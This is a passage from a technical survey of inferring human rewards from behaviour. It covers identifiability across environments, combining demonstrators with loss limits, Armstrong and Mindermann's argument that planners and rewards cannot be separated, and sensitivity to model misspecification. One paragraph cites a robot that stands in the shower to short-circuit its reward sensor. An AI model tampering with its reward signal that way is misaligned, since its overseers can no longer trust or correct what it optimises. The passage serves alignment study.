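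Environments that differ only slightly are also a practical problem. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the walking reward predicts that the translator picks the better action in 75.0% of hours in the second environment, instead of 73.1%. Telling these two rates apart with much confidence would take about 2,000 hours of observation, whereas a few dozen would be enough with a discount factor of 0.5. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that the equations have to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies don't cause large errors in the answer.

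The method also works only if the reward depends on nothing but the state and the action. If missing a connection itself upsets the commuter, her average reward for boarding the train changes with the odds of making the connection. r(s, a) then differs between the two environments, and the equations will give a wrong answer or none.

### Other people who want the same thing

Several people can be more informative than one if they share a goal and go wrong in different ways. Most methods for combining their behaviour assume a formula for their mistakes, such as softmax. Kim and colleagues ask only for a limit. For each person k, the observer declares a number εₖ, the most that this person could be losing compared with the best policy. A reward function r fits person k if

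(best possible utility under r) − (utility of k's policy under r) ≤ εₖ

The observer finds the reward functions that fit each person's behaviour and keeps those that fit everyone's. The conditions these functions must meet are linear, so the same software can handle them.

Watching a second person can reveal more about which option is best, even when both people choose badly. Suppose two couriers work for the same firm and can take route A, B or C. Route A is worth 1 to the firm and the other two are worth nothing. One courier splits his trips evenly between A and B, and the other between A and C, so each loses 0.5 compared with always taking A. An observer who doesn't know the values assumes that they are non-negative and add up to 1, and sets ε, the most each courier can lose, at 0.5. If she watches only the first courier, B could be worth 1 and A nothing. But then the second courier, who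 never takes B, would lose 1, which is more than his limit. With both couriers in the data, B and C can each be worth at most 2/3, while A can still be worth 1.

A newcomer shrinks the set exactly when some reward function still in it implies that he is losing more than his ε. This is more likely if he uses combinations of state and action that earlier people did not. For example, the set includes the reward function that gives the same positive reward to every combination used so far and zero to all others, because it makes all the earlier people optimal. If they used m combinations and the newcomer spends a share α of his time on other combinations, he loses α/m under this reward function, so any ε below α/m removes it. When m is large, ε must be small to meet this condition, but a larger ε can also shrink the set. For the second courier, α/m is 0.25, and an ε of 0.5 still shrank the set.

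Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how close this gets to the right answer. They measure the set of reward functions by its worst member, the one under which the truly optimal policy loses most. This loss is small if the limits are small and some mixture of the observed policies comes close to the optimal policy.

Their other guarantee doesn't require anyone to be close to optimal. Suppose r̃ is a wrong reward function, under which the truly optimal policy loses more than δ. The data rule out r̃ if they include a person k who meets two conditions for some reward function r′ that makes the truly optimal policy optimal. First, k's loss under r′ is within δ of k's limit, εₖ. Second, the optimal policy's lead over k is larger under r̃ than under r′. The lead under r′ is k's loss there, which is at least εₖ − δ, so the lead under r̃ is more than εₖ − δ. The optimal policy itself loses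 more than δ under r̃, so k's total loss exceeds εₖ and r̃ doesn't fit. If the data contain such a person for every wrong r̃, the optimal policy loses at most δ under every remaining reward function. A finite number of people is enough, but their limits have to be nearly exact, because a generous limit rules out very little.

Declaring too small a limit is worse, because it may rule out the true reward. If each courier loses 0.5 and the observer declares 0.1, route A can be at most 0.2 better than either of the others. If she declares 0, each courier's two routes must be equally good, so only the constant reward is left. Both guarantees assume that the true reward hasn't been ruled out. The observer can't detect the mistake from the constraints, because everyone is optimal under a constant reward and so the set is never empty.

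When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, which requires some independent way to judge performance. Comparing people would also help, because the constant reward no longer fits if the observer knows that one courier does better than another by at least 0.1. The set can then become empty, which would show that some of her declarations conflict.

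The method also depends on everyone wanting the same thing. If the couriers worked for two firms with different needs, the intersection would not describe what either firm needs, and again nothing in the constraints would show the mismatch.

### How well this worked in experiments

Kim and colleagues compared their method with a maximum entropy method that fits one reward function to everyone's choices. They prove that the maximum entropy method can fail badly even when the data include someone who is nearly optimal. Suppose there are two actions, one person who almost always takes the better one, and a crowd of people who always take the worse one. If the limit on the crowd's loss is 1, the largest possible loss, the crowd has no effect on the feasible set. The maximum entropy method also fits the crowd's choices, and if the crowd is large enough, it infers that the worse action is better.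 This happens because the method gives each member of the crowd some positive β, however small, whereas with β = 0 their choices would not affect its result.

Their first experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that work as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different for each demonstrator, so none was close to optimal. The table gives the loss of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps, where zero is perfect.

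| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 person | With 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows show that the combined behaviour of twenty people who each knew one shortcut was almost as informative as an expert's, but only with the method that didn't model their mistakes.

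A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic questions that require a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues trained the model to score answers, then tested whether it scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. It did so 64% of the time after training on one demonstrator and 75% after training on all five. The maximum entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

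These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The demonstrators' mistakes were simple and complemented one another, and everyone had the same goal. The researchers kept every ε at 0.1, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the limits are wrong. The method also still had to select one reward function from the set, again by choosing the one with the widest gap to a deliberately poor policy.

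### Using the rewards somewhere new

Observing behaviour in a second environment is informative because reward functions that imply the same behaviour in the first can imply different behaviour in the second. This is also a problem for anyone who infers rewards in one environment and wants to use them in another.

Skalse and Abate measure the disagreement with the *STARC distance*, short for "standardised reward comparison". They first replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Then they divide each result by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared values), which removes differences of scale. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results. It ranges from 0, when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

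The distance between R₁ and R₂ is useful because it bounds regret. Suppose a system switches to a policy that does better under R₂, but R₁ is what matters. The regret is the resulting loss under R₁, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. It is at most a constant times the distance, and in the worst case it is also at least a smaller constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

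The STARC distance is defined for particular transition probabilities and a particular discount factor. Under the softmax and maximum causal entropy models, all members of the feasible set are at distance 0 from one another in the environment where the observer watched the person. Skalse and Abate prove that this guarantee does not carry over to a new environment. If the discount factor changes at all, the greatest distance between members of the set is 1, provided that actions affect what happens next. The same is true if the transition probabilities change at all, even in a single state. Both results hold for all three standard behaviour models and for every observed policy.

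This sounds wrong at first, but the reason is simple. Potential shaping under the discount factor γ₁ adds γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step. If the person, or a system acting for her, now uses γ₂, we can write the same addition as

[γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is potential shaping under γ₂, so it does not change the ranking of policies. The rest is a real reward for reaching states with a high score. Its coefficient may be tiny, but the reward can still be arbitrarily large because the observed behaviour does not limit Φ.

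Suppose we start from the translator's library reward and give the library a score of 200 instead of the 10 that produced the walking reward. She then gets 181 for going to the library, loses 19 for every further hour there, and loses 200 if she goes home. With a discount factor of 0.9, going and staying is worth 181 − 171 = 10 to her, the same as under the library reward. With a discount factor of 0.91, the later losses weigh slightly more and the total is 181 − 192 = −11, so she should stay at home, whereas under the library reward she should still go. The change in discount factor has moved the two reward functions from distance 0 to distance 1. The same arithmetic applies if her discount factor was 0.91 all along and the observer wrongly assumed 0.9.

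Changes in the transition probabilities have a similar effect through S′-redistribution. Suppose the commuter's thrill at making her connection and her misery at missing it are 20 times larger than before, worth 200 and 800 minutes. At an 80% chance of making the connection, they still cancel out on average. If the chance falls to 79%, changing trains becomes 10 minutes worse for her than for the other commuter, so she switches to the direct train while the other commuter still changes trains.

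Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right may slide diagonally instead. They present two reward functions that both favour moving right on this grid. Once the floor is dry, one still rewards moving right, but the other rewards moving left.

Cao and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action. This rules out S′-redistribution, but it doesn't solve the problem of transfer to a new environment. The shaping term then contains an average of Φ over the next states. That average changes when the transition probabilities change, and the difference is again a real reward.

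The theorem concerns the worst pair in the set, because Skalse and Abate define the size of the set as the greatest distance between any two members. It doesn't show how many members disagree, or whether those that do are plausible. The smaller the change in the discount factor, the more extreme a reward function has to be for the ranking to reverse. In the translator's case, the ranking reverses only if the library's score is above 100 when the discount factor moves from 0.9 to 0.91, and above 1,000 when it moves to 0.901. The library reward and the walking reward still rank every policy in the same order at 0.91.

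An observer could therefore get some protection by limiting the size of the rewards. This works better under the softmax model with a known β, because the behaviour then fixes the scale of the rewards and a score of 200 requires large ones. Under optimal choice, the behaviour doesn't fix the scale, so the observer can divide every reward by 200 to satisfy the limit, and the reversal remains.

Skalse and Abate also sketch a probabilistic version of their analysis, leaving the details to future work. If the true reward function very probably belongs to some smaller class, such as simple functions or ones with few non-zero rewards, and the learning method searches that class, then any guarantee for the class holds with high probability. The class has to be chosen using other knowledge about people.

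## What can be inferred if we do not know how the person plans?

So far the observer has known something about how the person chooses, either a whole formula such as softmax or at least a limit on how much she could be losing. Researchers in both economics and machine learning normally assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, and then infer that reward (Rawat and Rust). In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that without any assumption about how a person chooses, her behaviour puts no limit on what she might want. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

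A pair (p, R) represents a person, where R is her reward function and p is her *planner*, a behaviour model that the observer doesn't know. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including skill, habit, forgetfulness and bias. A pair is *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives an example of an agent that repeatedly presses button 0. If someone else presses another button, X, the agent switches to button 1, and if they press X again, it switches back. Perhaps the agent wants to press button 0, and X works like forced brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press button 1, and X frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or perhaps X changes which button it enjoys pressing. All three accounts predict every press correctly, but they differ on whether pressing X benefits the agent.

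### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem shows that when the planner is unknown, the feasible set contains every reward function. This is because any reward function forms a compatible pair with a planner that outputs π regardless of the rewards. The behaviour also does little to narrow down the planner, since any planner that produces π for at least one reward function is part of a compatible pair.

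As before, watching the person for longer can't help, and now a new environment doesn't necessarily help either. Changing the discount factor could distinguish the translator's library reward from her walking reward only because the observer knew how she would act under each one. A planner that ignores the rewards can also match her behaviour in the new environment.

Most of these pairs are ridiculous. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three that they call degenerate, and we can easily apply them to the tea drinker. Their theorems deal with deterministic policies, so we can treat her policy as a calendar that names a drink for every morning, with tea on 60% of days, coffee on 30% and water on 10%.

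| Planner | Reward function | What a helpful machine should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the calendar whatever the rewards | 0 for every drink | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the drink with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the drink on today's calendar, 0 for the others | The drink she would have had anyway |
| Anti-greedy: takes the drink with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the drink on today's calendar, 0 for the others | Either of the other two |

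All three pairs reproduce the calendar exactly. In the first, she doesn't care what she drinks. In the second, she cares only about drinking whatever the calendar names. She never makes a mistake in either of these. In the third, she dislikes every drink she has chosen and chose it for that reason, so every choice is a mistake.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists choose among the many curves that pass through the same ten points by preferring simple ones, but the same preference does not eliminate the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question, and show that the degenerate pairs are very simple by this measure.

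In every compatible pair, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. A program that outputs the pair therefore needs only one short extra instruction to output the policy, so the shortest program for a compatible pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

Going the other way is just as cheap. Given a program for the policy, the indifferent planner needs only an instruction to ignore the rewards, and its reward function is the number 0. The greedy pair needs a reward function that checks whether an action matches the policy, and a planner that searches for the highest reward, which is a short loop in most programming languages. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs. So for each degenerate pair,

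K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest compatible pair) + c

where K is the length of the shortest program and c is a small constant.

Suppose the shortest program for the calendar is 1,000 bits long and each conversion takes 20 bits. Then no compatible pair is shorter than 980 bits, and the indifferent pair is at most 1,020 bits long. A realistic account of the drinker's tastes and lapses might take 1,100. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so the observer would consider the indifferent pair at least 2⁸⁰ times as likely as the realistic one.

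The realistic account has a closer rival too. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair is compatible whenever the original is, and it costs only the two minus signs. It has exactly the opposite reward function.

Under the softmax model with a coefficient of 1, the drinker's utilities are 1.79 for tea, 1.10 for coffee and 0 for water. The reversed pair has utilities of −1.79, −1.10 and 0, and a planner that makes worse drinks exponentially more likely. Both pairs give the same 60/30/10 split and the same prediction for a morning without tea. But a machine that acted on the reversed pair would serve water every day. If the original pair is the true one, she would get 1.79 less utility each morning than if she were served tea, whereas her own choices give her only 0.39 less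 on average.

Reversing the planner in the softmax formula means making β negative. Researchers who use the formula assume that β is positive, but they could not confirm this from any record of the person's choices.

### At least half the maximum regret

A machine that can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee good results by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann take this point from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that see a faulty version of their true reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the highest possible reading. If any fault is possible, the readings carry no information about the true reward, just as behaviour carries none when any planner is possible.

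Everitt and colleagues proved that whatever policy π the agent follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the maximum:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The proof relies on reversal. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let G(π, R) be the total that π collects over n steps. Each reward function R has a reverse, R⁻ = 1 − R. Every step pays R under one and 1 − R under the other, so the two totals always add up to n:

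G(π, R) + G(π, R⁻) = n

The worst policy under R is therefore the best one under R⁻, where it collects n − worst(R). Add the regret of π under both:

[best(R) − G(π, R)] + [n − worst(R) − (n − G(π, R))] = best(R) − worst(R)

At least one of the two regrets must be at least half of this gap. If we choose the R with the largest gap, that gap is the greatest regret any policy could have under any reward function, so at least one of the two regrets is at least half of that maximum.

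With only tea and coffee available, a machine that tosses a coin each morning reaches the bound exactly. If one drink is worth 1 and the other 0, it loses 0.5 a morning on average, whichever drink is the good one. With three drinks, the machine does best by serving each equally often, and its worst-case loss is then 2/3. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem. When the set of possible reward functions is uninformative enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in its worst case.

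The bound holds for every policy, including copying the person and leaving her alone, so it doesn't show that acting on inferred preferences is worse than doing nothing. It also covers only the worst case, which might not matter to a system that averages over the set. Most importantly, the proof works only if the set contains the reverse of each reward function. Everitt and colleagues see the result as unsurprising, and as a reason to spell out how the true reward relates to what the agent observes.

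### How strong is the simplicity argument?

The first theorem and the reversal hold whatever people are like. The argument about simplicity is less secure, partly because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating it are short. That restriction seems fair, though they acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

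The choice of language also affects the comparison between a pair and its reverse. Their lengths are close but need not be equal, and under the usual simplicity prior a difference of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. So Occam's razor might favour one of the two quite strongly, and it could easily be the wrong one. The difference in length may depend only on whether the language has a shorter command for finding a maximum than for finding a minimum, which has nothing to do with the person.

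A bigger gap in the argument is that Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a reasonable pair, one that fits human judgements about rationality, is noticeably longer than the degenerate ones. Their supporting arguments are mostly qualitative. One is that a reasonable pair has to describe biases in great detail. In a well-known anchoring experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to give the size of this effect for her and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

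They also argue that people's judgements about rationality depend on accidents of culture and history, which the policy alone doesn't determine. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have been trying to explain human rationality for thousands of years, and nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

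These arguments make it plausible that any reasonable account of a person is long. We would also have to show that it is longer than the shortest program for her behaviour, which is harder. Perhaps the shortest way to generate everything a person does is to simulate someone who wants things and pursues them imperfectly. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that simulation, and the reasonable pair might be the shortest. Physics also has degenerate theories, such as a "law" that lists everything that happens, yet physicists still do well by looking for simple laws.

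The best answer to this objection again relies on bias, because a reasonable pair determines both what the person does and how far each choice falls short of what she wanted. In the degenerate pairs, the shortfall is trivial to describe, since she either never makes a mistake or makes the same one every time. Unless there is a short rule for deriving her mistakes from her policy, a pair that contains them must be longer than a degenerate one. Nobody has found such a rule, which is some evidence for the conjecture but doesn't prove it. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair is still a problem, because it contains just as much detail about mistakes as the original.

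Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann considered measures that also count running time, but the indifferent pair takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function, or only the planner, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it could still allow a model in which the drinker is indifferent on odd days and greedy on even days. That model spreads the complexity more evenly and is no more sensible.

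### Does evidence beyond behaviour help?

If we ask the drinker and she says that she has too much coffee, we still have to interpret her answer, because speaking is also behaviour and her policy already includes it. Stuart Armstrong points out in *Learning human preferences* (2020) that one of the simplest explanations of everything people say and write is that they are always rational and speak for effect, like a dishonest politician. Novels and psychology textbooks are also full of information about human preferences, but only a reader who already has some idea of what a preference is can use it.

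Looking inside the person is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards will probably win. Or she may want Bob's affection and hope to flatter him by losing, because she has judged from his manner that he has the winning cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and Alice is rational under both.

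If we could read the algorithm in her head, we could tell which it was. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. But this works only if we know that the part of the algorithm called "cards" really refers to the cards, and the parts of a brain are not labelled. A complete brain scan would give us far more information, but we would still need a way to decide which parts count as wanting.

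### Adding assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation alone can't supply. They don't think inferring preferences is hopeless, because people often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions.

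The softmax model is one such assumption, and a strong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly, which is a poor description of someone with limited abilities. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano asks how to separate the good part of human decisions from the bad part. He recommends that research on inferring goals focus particularly on modelling human mistakes and on the difficulty of finding a better policy than the one the system learns from. Some researchers have tried to learn the planner from data, which introduces further assumptions.

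Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few assumptions are enough to infer preferences. For example, programmers tell an algorithm that anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often overlook options they have never seen before. From these examples, the algorithm learns roughly what a preference is. It can then start to use all the books and papers as information about preferences, not just as behaviour to predict.

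In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too tangled for this to work. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike other biases, such as hindsight bias. The brain also seems to reuse the same machinery for different purposes, as when moral feelings about purity draw on disgust. The algorithm would then go wrong as soon as it moved beyond its examples. Making it more intelligent wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier trained on wrong labels.

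In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. If the underlying preference is the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. This could reduce the number of assumptions needed, but it still assumes that switching from acting to approving changes people's biases more than it changes their preferences.

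*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a more systematic proposal based on *resource rationality*, the idea that many apparent mistakes are sensible uses of limited time and thinking power. The commuter who takes the direct train every day may be saving herself the effort of planning. An observer who assumes this would expect shortcuts that save effort rather than arbitrary errors, and would give more weight to decisions that the person had thought about for longer. The assumption also excludes the reversed planner, because looking for the worst option is not a sensible use of limited thinking power.

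Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this "may" avoid the problem, and their caution seems right. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version in which biases are efficient solutions for the environments people evolved in. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply in practice, and they objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

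### Inferring values from other values

Even with a good planner, behaviour covers only a small part of what people care about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Most people have never had a chance to show this preference, yet we can confidently attribute it to a stranger because a scorpion threatens other things almost everyone values, such as health.

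He proposes that machines do the same. The value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. Take Miriam, who gets a flu jab. If having flu is worth −100 to her, and she believes that the jab cuts her risk from 20% to 10%, then being vaccinated is worth

(0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × −100) − (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × −100) = 10

An observer who sees her get the jab and knows what she believes about it can also infer that she wants to avoid flu. With ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the observer might instead conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. That mistake resembles concluding that the translator likes the walk rather than the library, and it would lead to poor predictions if the jab stopped working.

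This method is useful for extending known values to new situations, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that people are rational about means and ends. The observer also needs prior information about the person's values and beliefs. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a man takes a can of anchovies from a shelf either because he wants anchovies or because he thinks it is tuna. The method also can't detect a reversal of values. If we change the sign of every intrinsic value in his formula, every other value changes sign too. Miriam would then want to catch flu, and would have the jab because she always acts against her own interests.

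De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a value depends on a false belief. For example, if someone wants to smoke only because he thinks it has little effect on his health, should a machine with more accurate information help him smoke?

### Is there a utility function to find?

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person has a reward function, even if nobody can identify it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people don't have one, at least not exactly. With a utility function, one option in any pair is better or the two are equally good. But people sometimes face choices where neither option seems better and the two don't seem equally good, such as whether to stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a secure country without political freedom. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one of them should decide it, but for many people it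 wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such gaps in their preferences.

They also object to reward functions that score one step at a time. These can't easily represent the wish to keep a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier. Utility functions over whole histories can represent it, but they make the identification problem worse. For example, if someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, one candidate utility function uses the same construction as the greedy pair, assigning 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to any other.

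On their view, people first evaluate their options in several different ways, then weigh these evaluations against one another as far as they can, and only then decide, so preferences are not basic. The tea drinker may value warmth, alertness and sleep, and have no settled rate of exchange between them. Her 60/30/10 split would then partly reflect which value happened to be on her mind each morning. The softmax calculation would still give tea a utility 0.69 higher than coffee, but this is no evidence that she has a utility function, because the calculation produces one for any set of percentages above zero.

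If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, a perfect planner would not be enough to recover a person's values, because a utility function that gives each option a single number could not represent those values. They suggest alternatives, such as utilities with several components or utilities expressed as ranges. These can leave some options unranked, but an observer would still need assumptions about how the person's values lead to her actions.

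Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede that utility functions are compact and can be good approximations. A complete list of someone's comparisons between possible futures would be impossibly long, and would give little guidance about a choice that wasn't on it. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. That probably includes choosing a morning drink or a route to work, but not choosing which country to live in.

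## How far can a small error in the model move the inferred utilities?

Even if a reward function describes what someone wants well enough, the observer's formula for how she chooses will be at least slightly wrong, because people don't follow the softmax formula exactly and observers don't know their exact discount factors. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the formula lead to errors in the inferred rewards. They found that some large errors are harmless, but some tiny ones can reverse the inferred preferences.

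### What it means to tolerate an error

Let f be the observer's behaviour model and g the rule the person really follows. If her reward function is R, her policy is g(R). The observer looks for a reward function that would produce this policy under f, and settles on some R′ with

f(R′) = g(R)

The model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if every such R′ is equivalent to R, whatever R is. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The looser one requires R and R′ to have the same optimal policies, which is enough for a system that can follow an optimal policy. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy isn't available.

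Two further conditions apply. First, f must be able to produce every policy that g can produce, since otherwise the observer may see behaviour that is impossible under her model. Second, f must pass the same test when the person really follows f. Otherwise, a poor model could pass because its flaws happened to cancel out the person's.

A wrong model can therefore never recover more than the right one would. If two non-equivalent reward functions lead the person to behave the same way, no choice of model will distinguish them.

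Skalse and Abate also prove a result that makes harmless errors easy to find. If f works when it is correct, it tolerates g exactly when the person always acts as f would predict for some reward function equivalent to her own. So an error in the model is harmless if it has the same effect on behaviour as replacing her reward function with an equivalent one.

### Which errors do no harm

Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling all leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Of these, only scaling changes a softmax policy, and doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. So a softmax model with the wrong β still recovers the whole ranking, but any other error in the model can change it. This is why assuming a coefficient of 2 for the tea drinker halved both utility gaps but left the drinks in the same order.

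The true β can depend on what the person wants, since someone with more at stake may choose more carefully, but it has to be the same in every state. Suppose the translator's real penalties are 1 for staying at home and 1 for leaving the library, but she is more alert in the library, with a β of 3 there and 1 at home. She leaves the library in only 5% of the hours she spends there. An observer who assumes that β is 1 everywhere infers penalties of 1 and 3, and concludes that she would rather never go out than cross the road every hour, when in fact she would rather cross the road.

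The observer does get the translator's optimal policy right. If only the optimal policies matter, an observer who assumes softmax will get them right for any person who takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. Even the requirement to take every action may not matter much, because most sensible learning methods would treat an action the person never takes as merely rare.

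A person who follows the maximum causal entropy model can fall outside this class, because she may choose a worse action more often than a better one. Suppose α is 10 and the commuter can take a direct train or go through an interchange with two equally fast onward trains. The direct train is 3 minutes better. But under this model, having two ways onward adds 0.9 × 6.9 = 6.2 minutes to the value of the interchange, so she chooses it 58% of the time. An observer who assumes softmax concludes that the interchange is the better route.

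Under the optimal-choice model, an observer learns only which actions are optimal, so any error that changes the data also changes the inferred optimal policies. If the translator walks home once by mistake, the observer must conclude that leaving the library is as good as staying.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
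| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Softmax | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and others with no simple description | A wrong α |

A better formula might not tolerate much more. A model is *continuous* if small changes in the rewards lead to small changes in the policy. If a continuous model's policy does not depend on the scale of the rewards, we can shrink any reward function towards zero without changing its policy. By continuity, that policy must also approach the policy for the all-zero reward, so the two must be the same. Every reward function then has the same policy, which makes the model useless. A useful continuous model must therefore respond to scale for at least some reward functions, and Skalse and Abate expect many such models to tolerate a wrong noise level, as softmax does.

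### Nearly the right policy

So far we have classed an inferred reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not. To measure how wrong it is, Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance, which is 1 when two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders. They consider a person whose policy, whatever her reward function, is within a small distance δ of the one the model predicts. They call her rule for turning a reward function into a policy a *δ-perturbation* of the model. This covers any slight flaw in the formula, as well as an observer who has the right formula but has estimated the policy from a limited record of behaviour.

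A model is *ε/δ-separating* if it maps any two reward functions more than ε apart to policies more than δ apart. Skalse and Abate prove that the error in the inferred rewards stays within ε under every δ-perturbation of a model if and only if the model is ε/δ-separating.

To see why, suppose that two very different reward functions lead to almost the same policy. Imagine a person who, with either reward function, acts as the model predicts for the other. Her behaviour is always close to what the model predicts for her actual reward function, but the observer infers the wrong one every time. If the two policies were more than δ apart, a perturbation of size δ could not turn one into the other.

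The optimal-choice model fails this test when ε is small, because some quite different reward functions lead to the same policy. Every continuous model, including softmax and maximum causal entropy, fails for every ε below 1 and every δ above 0.

Suppose a person with β = 1 chooses each morning between tea, worth 0.01, and coffee, worth −0.01. She chooses tea on 50.5% of mornings. If we swap the utilities, she chooses it on 49.5%. The two policies differ by one percentage point, but the reward functions are opposites, at distance 1. Dividing the utilities by ten changes the percentages to 50.05% and 49.95%, and shrinking them further can bring the difference below any positive δ. Even with the right model, an observer who sees tea chosen on 50.5% of mornings needs about 38,000 mornings before a 95% confidence interval excludes an even split.

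This person barely cares which drink she gets, since a machine that wrongly serves her coffee every day leaves her only 0.02 a morning worse off than one that serves tea. The STARC distance still counts this as a complete failure because it measures the loss relative to what is at stake, which is also 0.02. The two reward functions are almost identical in straight-line distance, which Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) used to analyse wrong models. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof uses only reward functions very close to zero. They think people are unlikely to have such reward functions and learning methods are unlikely to return them.

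But the reply works only if the observer knows β. If a person chooses tea and coffee almost equally often, she may barely mind which she gets, or she may be very bad at choosing the one she prefers. Someone with a β of 0.01 and a utility gap of 2 also chooses tea on 50.5% of mornings, and serving her coffee instead lowers her utility by 2 each morning.

Skalse and Abate prove in an appendix that the problem remains even if we exclude tiny reward functions by giving every reward function the same length, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared rewards. Potential shaping can make a reward function longer without changing what it implies about behaviour. In the example, setting tea to 0.714 and coffee to 0.700 gives a length of 1, and so does swapping the two values. The two reward functions are still opposites, and the person still chooses tea on 50.4% of mornings under one and 49.6%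 under the other.

The theorem doesn't cover a limit on the gap between the best and worst options, which shaping can't change. Suppose the gap between tea and coffee has to be at least 1, and β is 1. Then someone who prefers tea chooses it on at least 73% of mornings, and someone who prefers coffee chooses tea on at most 27%, so a small perturbation can't make one preference look like the other.

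A minimum gap isn't enough with three drinks. Suppose one person values tea, coffee and water at 20, 10 and 0, and another values them at 20, 0 and 10. Both choose tea on more than 99.99% of mornings, so their policies are almost identical, but the distance between their reward functions is 0.5. The observer would need an upper limit on the gap as well as a lower one, and to set either limit she would already have to know roughly how much people care and how carefully they choose.

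### A wrong discount factor

Suppose someone gives up a reward S now for a reward L five steps later. If she chooses optimally, L must still be worth at least S after discounting:

γ⁵L ≥ S, or L ≥ S/γ⁵

What we infer about L depends on the discount factor we assume, and more so when the delay is longer.

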